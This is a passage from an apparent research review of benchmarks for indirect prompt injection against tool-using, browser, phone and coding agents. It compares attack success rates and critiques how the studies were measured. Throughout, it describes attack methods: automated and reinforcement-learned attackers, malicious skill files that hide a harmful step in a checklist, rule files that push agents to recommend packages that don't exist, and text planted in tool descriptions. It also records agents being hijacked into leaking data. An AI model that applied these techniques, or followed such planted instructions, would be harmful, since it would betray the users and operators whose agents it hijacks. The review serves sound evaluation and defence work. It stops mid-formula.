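### Automated attacks on AgentDojo

Researchers now commonly use AgentDojo to compare automated attackers. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, built an extended version, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, for research on agent hijacking, its term for a type of indirect prompt injection. CAISI's technical staff discuss how to improve such tests in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

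*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two automated search methods, TAP and GCG, on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. TAP's settings allowed roughly 100 candidates per run. GCG adjusted 30 tokens over 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 per run. But it scored candidates by the probability of a chosen reply instead of running the agent each time. The researchers ran each search four times and tested each resulting text six times.

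On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of trials when it wrote a task-specific text for each pair and 45.2% when it wrote one reusable wrapper for many goals. GCG succeeded in 23.0% and 24.1%, respectively. A version of GCG that picked replacements at random did about as well, so the gradients contributed little. On GPT-5, the two forms of TAP succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of trials. Across the repeated runs, however, the reusable form succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, and the task-specific form on about 14%.

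The result also depends on which model writes the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the reusable attacks instead of GPT-5, their success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Attacker models sometimes refused because of their safety training, and some wrote text warning the target that it was reading an injection. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak or unwilling attacker.

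In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small attacker model by reinforcement learning. Their method, AutoInject, adds a learned ending to a plain instruction. It can use up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker goal. Another model compares each new ending with the best so far to provide graded feedback.

| Target | Best single template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
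| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |

AutoInject, like the evolutionary search, could try many texts per pair, while the template had only one. A test by Chen and colleagues on the banking tasks helps separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. They switched off both the training and the comparison feedback, leaving an ordinary language model that wrote many endings and kept any that worked. Against GPT-4.1 nano, this model succeeded in 90.5% of cases, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Against GPT-5 nano, it succeeded in 17.4%, compared with 36.6% for the full method. Repeated tries thus account for nearly all of AutoInject's success against GPT-4.1 nano, the weaker target, and about half against GPT-5 nano.

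Comparisons between automated methods also depend on how researchers set up the competing methods. Chen and colleagues report 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP. That TAP figure matches the one Hofer and colleagues obtained with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP reached 44.6%, which would eliminate AutoInject's apparent lead.

### Three attempts at a computer-use agent

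The studies so far in this section tested agents that call tools. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive attacker on both tool use and graphical interfaces. Its larger test has 576 cases in 11 scenarios and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with simulated services. Each attack method had at most three attempts per case, and a case counted as a success only if the changed files, logs or received messages showed that the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

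| Backbone model | Single instruction | Hand-written, several steps | MUZZLE | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 17.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 17.2% |

The target is the same across each row, so differences within a row come from the attacks. MUZZLE was built for web agents and Rong and colleagues had to adapt it, so its rates here may understate how well it can work. The gap between hand-written attacks and Conartist is large for every model, but it reflects Conartist's better planning as well as its use of feedback.

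The results by attempt give some evidence that revision helped. Conartist broke 90 of the 576 cases on its first attempt against Qwen3.5-Plus, 39 of the remaining 486 (8.0%) on its second, and 56 of the remaining 447 (12.5%) on its third. If Conartist had repeated the same attacks, the rate should have stayed level or fallen, because it would have broken the easiest cases first. Instead, the rate rose between the second and third attempts, although chance could have contributed.

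Conartist did far worse without feedback or knowledge of the user's exact task. It reused strategies from earlier tests and succeeded in 3.65% of cases when the researchers changed the goal of the user's task, and in 2.78% when they assigned tasks at random. These rates don't separate the effect of the missing feedback from the effect of not knowing the task, but they suggest that an outsider with one attempt at an unknown task is much less dangerous than the main table implies.

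The graphical test used RedTeamCUA's forum scenario and had only 24 cases. With Qwen3.5-Plus, Conartist succeeded in 16 of them (66.7%, exact 95% confidence interval about 45% to 84%) and MUZZLE in 9. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose provider also screened screenshots for injections, Conartist succeeded in 4. Graphical tests are small partly because they are slow and expensive. A case took 52 minutes on average and cost $0.92 to $4.42, compared with less than two minutes and about 10 cents in OpenClaw.

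### Hand-written attacks on recent models

Nicholas Saban's *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, the source of the zero-in-140 result discussed earlier, by contrast uses only attack texts that a person wrote without automated optimisation. Its benchmark, CUA-HANDCRAFTED, has eight simulated websites, 24 multi-step tasks and 56 attack templates, some based on prose descriptions in earlier papers. The agents received both screenshots and the accessibility tree.

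The reported total of 793 browser episodes combines several different tests. In 564 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did single-step tasks. Attacks succeeded about 6% to 7% of the time, nearly always by convincing the agent that its task was already finished. Only 158 episodes used the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and these covered a small part of the benchmark's possible combinations of task and attack.

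The published attack success rate of zero comes from 140 of those 158 episodes. Saban excluded one banking task because its answer key gave an outdated balance. That task contained the only two successful attacks, which Saban discloses. In them, each model stopped after reading that the task was complete. With the wrong balance, no one could judge whether the agent had done the user's task, but they could still judge whether it had obeyed the attacker, so keeping the task seems more reasonable when measuring attacks. The published breakdown also implies that the 140 episodes include four runs with no attack. Among attacked runs alone, the success rate is low either way, at 0 of 136 without the banking task and 2 of 152 (1.3%) with it.

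Other results support the claim that these models resisted the templates. Sonnet 4.6 followed none of the attacks in 24 runs with four different system prompts, including one that told it to follow notices on the page. Saban takes this as evidence that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than the prompt. Ten attacks that rewrote existing parts of the page, including its heading and form labels, also failed in all 40 runs, which makes it less likely that the agents never received the text.

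The attacks that imitated earlier papers failed in all 40 runs, but this is weaker evidence. The runs covered only two tasks, and GPT-5.4 never completed one of them because it ran out of steps. In runs on tasks the model could complete, the attacks succeeded 0 times out of 28. If the runs were independent, this would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 12%.

Saban got a different result in a separate test with VPI, an existing attack set with pop-ups and messages. The test ran VPI's unmodified pages 50 times on the same two models. Although nobody had optimised the attack texts for these newer models, the agents started towards the attacker's goal in 5 of 20 runs with malicious emails or chat messages and 1 of 30 with pop-ups. None typed the credentials that the test checked for, and login pages blocked most of the agents that left for an outside site.

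### Does optimised wording explain the high published rates?

Saban contrasts the 0% rate with the 42% to 98% reported in earlier papers and concludes that much of the difference comes from wording found by reinforcement learning. On this view, safety training has taught models to reject the kinds of sentences human attackers write, while an optimiser finds strange wording that training did not cover.

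The argument rests partly on an audit of six papers. For each, Saban checked whether the original model was still available, whether the authors had released the optimised texts or the attacker that wrote them, and how well a hand-written imitation worked on newer models.

| Audited work | Highest rate listed | Original model still available? | Texts released? | Imitation on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
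| RL-Hammer | 98% | Partly | No | 0 of 40 |
| WASP | 58.3% (intermediate) | No | No | 0 of 40 |
| TRAP | 25% | Partly | No | 0 of 40 |
| RedTeamCUA | 60% | Partly | No | Not tested |
| MUZZLE | "High" | Partly | No | 0 of 2 |
| Pop-ups | 86% | Yes, as an older model | Partly | 1 of 30 |

The three entries of 0 of 40 refer to the same 40 runs, which used ten templates based on several papers, so they are not separate replications. Saban counts four papers that tested a retired model and did not release their attack texts, but some of these papers tested several models, only some of which have been retired. The audit strengthens the earlier case for sharing attack texts, at least with other researchers.

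Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all the high rates, because WASP and the pop-up study used fixed templates. Saban also cites OS-BLIND, a benchmark of harmful situations on a desktop, where hand-crafted attacks succeeded 73% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. OS-BLIND has a different threat model, but its attacks also succeeded often without optimised wording.

The earlier papers also attacked older models. According to Anthropic figures that Saban quotes, browser attacks in one internal test succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. A new model can therefore greatly reduce the success rate by itself. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the model's age, someone would need to run the same scenarios for all four cells of the next table.

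| | Older models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hand-written or template | WASP: o1 diverted in 85.7% of runs; Saban: 0 of 95 on Sonnet 4, tasks of several steps | Saban: 0 of 140; Rong and colleagues: 5.2% on GPT-5.4 |
| Optimised or adaptive | RL-Hammer: 98% on GPT-4o, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Saban: 0 of 100; Rong and colleagues: 21.4% on GPT-5.4 |

Saban's 0 of 95 on Sonnet 4 is a problem for both explanations. That model is older, and nobody had optimised the texts for it, but they misled it no more often than they misled its successors. The templates may have been weak, or the tasks may have left little room for distraction. Either would also contribute to a zero on newer models.

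Saban ran an automated search on the two newer models, and all 100 attempts failed. The search added random tokens to the end of a hand-written text and mutated the best ending so far, with at most five queries for each of ten combinations of task and text per model. AutoInject had 260 queries and Nasr's search had 800. Even against undefended GPT-5 Mini, Nasr's search needed a median of 58 queries when it succeeded. Saban's search also returned only whether the agent had followed the attack, and since every attempt failed, there was never a better ending to build on. The search therefore in effect tested 100 nearly random endings, and its result is not evidence for or against optimised wording. Saban acknowledges that a stronger attacker might succeed, but also calls the result a "ceiling", which five queries per combination cannot establish.

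Rong and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of attack affects how often a recent model is misled. They used GPT-5.4 throughout, and changing the attack raised the rate from 5.2% to 21.4%. But Conartist also plans its attacks around the user's task, so the increase can't be attributed to wording alone.

### From failed hand-written attacks to robustness

A developer whose agent resists every hand-written attack may want to conclude that it is robust. That inference needs four premises:

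1. The hand-written attacks failed.
2. The test would have shown successes if the agent had been vulnerable to those attacks.
3. Real attackers will not use much stronger attacks.
4. The tasks and places in the test resemble those the agent will meet in use.

The first premise is nearly true of CUA-HANDCRAFTED. The two banking successes make the rate 1.3% instead of zero, a difference that would hardly change a practical decision.

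One might doubt the second premise because the detector may miss attacks or the agent may never see them. Saban can reply that the same detector recorded successes on older models and that attack text placed at the top of the page also failed. This answers the worry that the test is broken, but the sample may still be too small, since a few templates on a few tasks could all fail while others would work.

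The third premise has the strongest evidence against it, because the search by Nasr and colleagues often succeeded where a fixed template never had. The premise can reasonably be defended for agents that face only casual attackers, since many attackers, such as sellers who plant text in a listing, get no feedback, and Conartist's success fell to about 3% under similar conditions. That defence does not cover agents that an attacker can practise on in private.

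The fourth premise is easy to overlook because a large total can hide uneven coverage. In the tests by Rong and colleagues, hand-written attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30 of 576 cases, and 27 of those were in the travel and database scenarios. A developer who tested only the other nine scenarios would have seen 3 successes in 474 cases, or 0.6%, and thought the agent almost immune. Saban found an even larger contrast between browsing and coding, and hand-written attacks on the same two models often worked in coding.

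Without the third and fourth premises, the developer can conclude only that the agent resists these texts on these tasks. That is still useful for checking whether a new version has become worse. Saban limits the conclusion in the same way and warns against citing CUA-HANDCRAFTED as evidence that agents are safe in deployment.

### Does automated search find the worst case?

The opposite mistake is to treat the rate from an automated search as the highest that any attacker could achieve. It is the highest only if the search can produce the strongest attack, its scores lead towards that attack, and it runs long enough to find it.

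Most searches vary only part of what an attacker can change. AutoInject writes an ending for a fixed instruction, and Nasr's search rewrites the text but keeps the user's task, the text's location and the attacker's goal. Researchers may fix these other parts because they want the worst wording for a given scenario and a test that is easier to interpret. Even with that narrower aim, Nasr's search failed to break nine of the 29 scenarios that people broke. Nasr and colleagues suggest that more runs might close the gap, and so concede that one run had not found the worst case.

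The scores that guide an automated search can also be wrong. When the judge in the study by Hofer and colleagues predicted that an attack on GPT-5 would succeed, it was right only 29.4% of the time. In one of Nasr's experiments, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string, which showed nothing useful about the defence. Such errors need not inflate the published rate if a separate check decides the final result, as in AgentDojo, which checks whether the agent actually sent the email or transferred the money. But the errors do waste the search's budget, so they tend to make the agent look safer than it is.

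Nasr and colleagues report that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, which could mean that it had found everything there was to find or that it was stuck. Results on Meta-SecAlign 70B are a reason to take the second possibility seriously in general. AutoInject succeeded in 21.9% of cases against this model, while Nasr's search reached 96%. These rates don't rank the methods, because Chen and colleagues had chosen particularly hard tasks, and Nasr's search had more queries and saw more of the target's output. Still, a developer who had seen only the 21.9% result would have had little reason to expect 96%.

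A search gives a lower bound on the share of scenarios in which a working attack exists. If the judge is correct, every success proves that an attack exists for that scenario, whereas a failure shows only that this attacker didn't find one. Results from different attackers can therefore be combined by counting a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. In the 29 shared scenarios, the search alone gives a lower bound of 69%, and adding the human competitors raises it to 100%. Because adding attackers can only raise the bound, a low rate is stronger evidence that an agent is hard to mislead when people and several kinds of search have all tried, with budgets large enough to have broken comparable agents.

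## Comparing agents and backbone models

Two agents can have different misleading rates because one is easier to mislead or because the tests differed. For example, AgentHazard's average misleading rate for texts written by human experts is 28.8% in the 2025 version and 42.0% in the 2026 revision, although both tested many of the same phone agents.

### Why the average rose from 28.8% to 42.0%

The first version's average of 28.8% includes the navigate scenarios, which had by far the lowest rate and which the revision dropped. Without them, the average is 39.0%, only 3 points below the revision's.

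The revision also has about twice as many live tasks, averages two runs of each and covers a different set of agents. To keep the agents the same, the next table compares results for six combinations of agent and model that Liu and colleagues tested in both versions.

| Agent and backbone model | 2025, all three actions | 2025, click and terminate only | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, GPT-4o | 34.1% | 46.9% | 50.5% |
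| M3A, GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| UGround, GPT-4o | 30.1% | 39.8% | 49.6% |
| Aria UI, GPT-4o | 33.4% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| T3A, DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 41.4% |
| AutoDroid, GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 27.6% | 32.4% |
| Mean | 31.9% | 43.2% | 47.2% |

Most of the rise probably comes from dropping the navigate scenarios, which raises the mean for these six by about 11 points, while all the other changes together add 4. This is an inference from published averages, since the tasks changed too. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might think that phone agents had become much easier to mislead in nine months.

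### What the average gives weight to

The revision's live tests cover 13 configurations, each a combination of an agent and a backbone model. Ten of them use GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

| Backbone model | Configurations | Mean MR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 36.9% |
| UI-TARS | 1 | 8.8% |

The 13 printed rates average 41.2%, slightly less than the 42.0% that Liu and colleagues report. Averaging within each backbone first, and then across the four, gives 34.1%. This second average is lower mainly because UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, counts for a quarter of it but only a thirteenth of the first. Both calculations are legitimate, but the headline figure mostly reflects two old OpenAI models.

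The mix of scenarios can also decide which model ranks higher. In the static tests, Claude 4 Sonnet had an MR of 22.8% for clicks and 6.0% for termination, while DeepSeek-R1 had 9.0% and 47.4%. If *w* is the share of termination scenarios in a test, the overall rates are

Claude 4 Sonnet: 22.8 − 16.8*w*

DeepSeek-R1: 9.0 + 38.4*w*

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 have equal MRs when *w*, the share of scenarios that concern termination, is 0.25. The published averages imply that this share is about 54% in AgentHazard's static scenarios, so Claude looks far safer, with an MR of 13.7% against DeepSeek-R1's 29.8%. If the models behaved the same way in a test with 10% termination scenarios, the ranking would reverse, with Claude at 21.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 12.8%.

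*MIRAGE* (2026), a study of phone agents that read only screenshots, found a similar effect. It ran 1,111 attacks with 11 goals on five agents, and the attacker's goal affected success more than the choice of agent did. Comparing attack success rates from different papers is therefore risky if the agents were tested on different mixes of goals.

### Separating the scaffold from the backbone

GPT-4o's MR in the live tests ranges from 36.5% to 50.5% depending on the scaffold. In the static tests, the models' average MRs range from 13.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 62.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The widths of these ranges can't be used to compare the effects of backbone and scaffold, because they come from different tests and each depends on which scaffolds or models the researchers included. In the live tests, GPT-4o-mini's MR was about 27 points higher in M3A (59.0%) than in AutoDroid (32.4%), while replacing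 it with GPT-4o in M3A changed the rate by less than 9 points.

The effects of scaffold and backbone may also not simply add up:

MR = overall average + scaffold effect + backbone effect + interaction

The interaction is the effect of a particular pairing of scaffold and backbone beyond their separate effects. If it is large, no ranking of backbones holds in every scaffold. There is some sign of this in the 2025 results. Across click and terminate scenarios, GPT-4o-mini was misled more often than GPT-4o in M3A (63.5% against 46.9%) but less often in AutoDroid (27.6% against 36.2%). The AutoDroid gap could be due to chance, since there were at most 58 tasks per action.

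Measuring how backbone and scaffold interact requires running every backbone in every scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a test that changed only the scaffold, including its system prompt and tool definitions, and kept the model, sampling settings and tasks fixed. Success on coding tasks held up well across scaffolds. Running attacked tasks in the same design would show how much the scaffold alone affects the MR.

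The choice of scaffold may affect task success less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of coding tasks in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much more elaborate one. These are only two pairs of results, and vulnerability need not follow the same pattern. For example, a scaffold that marks untrusted text could lower the MR without changing the success rate.

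### Does vision make agents easier to mislead?

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that adding vision makes phone agents more capable but also more vulnerable. Their static tests gave these MRs:

| Backbone model | Text only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

The pattern is the same for all three models, but each type of input had its own scaffold: T3A for text, UGround for screenshots, and M3A for both. UGround uses a second model to find where to click, so its results reflect more than the change of input. Comparing T3A with M3A isolates the effect of screenshots better, because T3A is essentially M3A without them.

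The 2026 results for Claude 4 Sonnet do not fit the claim. Its MR was 18.6% with screenshots alone, 11.3% with screenshots and text, and about 11.2% with text alone (inferred from the published average). Adding a screenshot to the text made almost no difference, but removing the text made the model easier to mislead. GPT-4o still had a high MR of 63.2% with both inputs, so the effect of vision seems to depend on the model.

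The type of input also affects whether an agent can carry out its decisions. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a study of how to shorten accessibility trees, reports success rates of 7.0% from screenshots and 15.6% from the tree. In one task, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page. The agent recognised the dialog when given the screenshot but clicked in the wrong place, and when given the tree it did not realise that the dialog blocked the page. An agent that accepts a planted instruction but misses the button does not count as misled under a click rule, so the MR of a screenshot-only agent may understate how often the planted text persuades the model.

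*BrowseSafe++* controls the content better by checking that each planted text survives in all four versions of a page: HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot. It asked models to detect attacks and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops with both missed attacks and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 83.2 on its best text version to 78.7 on screenshots, whereas GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78.4 to 37.5. Even among text versions, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but lower on Markdown and the accessibility tree.

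However, detection scores cannot replace misleading rates. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

### The same words in a different place

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo to find out whether the models' rankings depend on where the attack appears (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*). They placed identical text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to call. They kept the user's task, attacker's goal, scaffold and success rule the same.

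Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 reversed order (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one place was of very little use for predicting its rank in the other.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |

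Chance could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal rates, but it can't explain shifts as large as these. The comparison between models is less controlled than the one between places. For instance, GPT-4.1 had 45 banking cases and GPT-5.4 had 144. If the smaller sets contained easier or harder attacks, that would distort the ranking of models, but not the shift within a single model.

For most models, testing only tool output came close to finding the higher of the two rates. The median model's rate was 1.4 points higher in its riskier place than in tool output. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 raised the mean difference to 9.1 points. Each model's riskier place was also fairly stable across tasks. The place that was riskier in three of AgentDojo's four task groups was also riskier in the fourth 77% of the time. A developer can therefore use earlier results to decide where to test first.

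Different attackers can write to the two places. Anyone whose message a tool returns can plant text in the tool's output, but the tool's supplier writes its description. A reader who trusts the suppliers can reasonably ignore the second column. An equivalent experiment on computer-use agents would put the same text in a notification, a post and a file name. AgentHazard's software could already do much of this.

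### Browser agents and coding agents

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* compares browsing with coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 multi-step browser attacks in the published count. Saban then tested the same models as coding agents that load "skill files", documents with instructions and commands for a type of task. The attacks used malicious skill files to try to make the agent send private code or passwords to an attacker.

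| Model | Browser attacks | Coding, best method | Coding, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 for both models together | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Same total | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |

All 40 successes against Sonnet 4.6 came from one hand-written attack, which hid the harmful step in a long checklist of ordinary work. The other two methods failed in all 80 runs. The 100% figure therefore reflects only the checklist attack.

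The tests differed in more than the surface, although Saban argues that only the surface changed and that developers have trained their models mainly against browser attacks. An agent is supposed to follow a skill file but treat a web page as information. The attack texts and goals also differed, and a language model judged the coding runs while a program checked the browser runs.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, show the opposite pattern, with attacks often succeeding in computer use but never in coding. Training that protects browsers better than coding tools would not explain this. More likely, "coding" and "browsing" are each too broad to have a single rate, because much depends on which file or page element contains the attack. Saban's recommendation to report a separate rate for each surface makes sense under either explanation.

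### Does a more capable model resist better?

The evidence on whether more capable models are more robust is mixed. In the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a model's family and training predicted robustness better than its capability did. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that more capable models were more susceptible. The attack uses a coding agent's file of standing rules to make the agent recommend software packages that don't exist. With the same scaffold, its success rate against GPT-5.5 was 97.92% in tasks that use the Pandas library.

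A training experiment in the 2026 version of AgentHazard better separates capability from resistance because it starts from a single model. Liu and colleagues trained one copy on ordinary phone tasks and another on tasks that included planted text, then tested both on difficult static screens.

| Training | Clean success | MR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary tasks | 44.6% | 74.6% |
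| Tasks with planted text | 43.0% | 30.6% |

Ordinary training made the model four times as successful and somewhat easier to mislead. The two trained copies were almost equally capable, but their MRs differed by 44 points. At least for this model, experience with planted text affected the MR far more than skill at the task did.

Limits on each run can also distort comparisons across capability levels. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 19 models, reports an attack success rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It attributes this to a cost cap that cut many of the model's runs short, and warns against reading the low rate as robustness. A dollar cap allows an expensive model fewer steps than a cheap one, which can make the expensive model look safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.4%, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so even when it avoided the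 attacker's goal, it did not always complete the user's task.

One remedy is to compare two agents only on tasks that both complete in clean runs. This reduces the floor effect described earlier and removes many failures due to incompetence, but the result applies only to those tasks, which are probably the easier ones.

### Reasoning mode, system prompt and version

In recent computer-use tests, extended reasoning modestly lowered attack success rates for two models but showed no sign of helping a third. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 figures, gives one-attempt success rates of 12.0% with extended reasoning and 14.4% without it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17.8% and 20.0% for Opus 4.6, and 0.43% and 0.39% for Mythos Preview.

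The reasoning mode matters more when it differs between the models being compared. In Anthropic's earlier test, Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 14.2% with extended reasoning, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6 without it. With standard reasoning for both, Sonnet 4.6's rate is about half that of Sonnet 4.5 (14.4% against 28.4%). This comparison is still somewhat uncertain because the attacks may have changed between the two reports.

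System prompts are also easy to overlook. In Saban's test of four system prompts, described earlier, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 even without a defensive prompt, so the test can't show how much a prompt matters against stronger attacks. Sakib and colleagues found that repeating the user's request in the prompt cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4% on three models. The rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%, so whether the prompt looks useful depends on where the attack appears.

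A model's name may also cover several versions, released on different dates and trained differently. When a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can test it again. Saban had planned to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet to allow comparison with older studies, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

Researchers can compare a retired model A with a new model C indirectly if a third model, B, was in both the old test and the new one. They add the gap between A and B in the old test to the gap between B and C in the new one. This assumes the gaps would be the same in either test, which is doubtful given how often rankings reverse. Testing the old and new models together before the old one is retired is much better.

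### The newest models

Rankings of recent models also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original planted texts and then with versions that a program revised over up to 64 attempts.

| Backbone model | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
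| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

Kimi K2 ties for second place against the original texts but comes last against the revised ones, while Sonnet 5 moves from fourth to first. Seven of the 21 pairs of models change order. The first column is based on few successful attacks, with 5 against GPT-5.5 and 21 against Sonnet 5, whereas the second shows large differences among the stronger models.

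Changing the attacker's goal has a similar effect. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Some attacks were meant to replace the user's task with an unrelated one. Others kept most of the correct answer but changed a detail, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement, or added something harmful, such as a private phone number. Each case allowed three attempts, with attacks fixed in advance.

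All seven models were more vulnerable to attacks that stayed close to the task. In language tasks, Meta-SecAlign 70B failed 3.2% of the time when the attack's goal was unrelated to the task, 36.7% when the goal was an incorrect detail and 18.4% when it was a harmful addition. The models also ranked differently for incorrect and harmful goals. A model can therefore learn to reject obvious changes of subject without learning to protect the details of its answer.

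The ranking of models in Huang and colleagues' tests also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 activated planted buttons and links less often than GPT-6.1 Sol but had a higher overall attack success rate. Similarly, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its own coding and computer-use tests in June 2026, but Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan.

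Developers' own reports are hard to compare. Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates by surface and number of attempts, OpenAI published only benchmark scores, and Google described only improvements over its previous models.

Many older tests no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about an automated attacker, states that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Such low attack success rates make rankings unreliable. Detecting the difference between true rates of 0.5% and 1% with 80% probability takes about 4,700 independent runs per model. For models this resistant, using stronger attacks is a more practical way to find differences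 than repeating weak ones.

### What a paper should report

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, describes its agents unusually well. It gives each model's full identifier and temperature, the type of agent loop and the limit of 500 messages, and it states that the agents had no system message unless a defence supplied one. A reader comparing two agents also needs to know what the scenarios contained and how often each event occurred.

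The next table shows a report on two invented agents that use the same scaffold with different backbone models.

| What to report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone model and version | Model X, 14 September 2026 | Model Y, 2 October 2026 |
| Reasoning mode and temperature | Standard, 1.0 | Standard, 1.0 |
| Scaffold and system prompt | M3A, prompt published | Same |
| Input | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Same |
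| Limit per run | 40 steps, no cost cap | Same |
| Runs that reached the limit | 3 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Safeguards outside the model | None | None |
| Scenarios | 150 click, 150 termination, 12 apps | Same |
| Attack | Fixed texts, tuned on neither agent | Same |
| Attempts per scenario | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | Published rule, 100 runs checked by hand | Same |
| Crashed runs | 2, all rerun | 4, all rerun |
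| Clean success | 246 of 300 (82%) | 192 of 300 (64%) |
| Clean runs that match the rule | 6 of 300 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Attacked runs that reached the text | 288 of 300 (96%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| MR, click | 48 of 150 (32%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| MR, termination | 24 of 150 (16%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| MR, all scenarios | 72 of 300 (24%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Success under attack | 186 of 300 (62%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
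| Results for each scenario | Published | Published |

B's overall MR is 4 points lower. If exactly one of the two agents was misled in 84 of the 300 scenarios, the formula for paired comparisons given earlier gives a margin of plus or minus 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. B also reached the planted text less often. Among runs that reached it, both agents have an MR of 25%.

The separate rates are more useful for choosing between A and B. A clicks planted elements twice as often as B, but B ends tasks early more often. Someone whose agent can spend money might choose B because it clicks fewer planted elements, even though it completes fewer tasks. A would probably be the better choice for an agent that only files documents.

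## What a measured rate says about agents in use

An MR of 24% means that the agent was misled in 24% of the attacked runs in a test, all of which contain planted text. The figure can't be read as the share of ordinary work in which the agent is misled, because most screens in ordinary use contain no planted text. To forecast harm from a test rate, a reader also needs to know how often the agent meets an attack and how often a misled action does damage.

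### From a test rate to a number of harms

For each page an agent opens,

P(harm) = *e* × *m* × *h*

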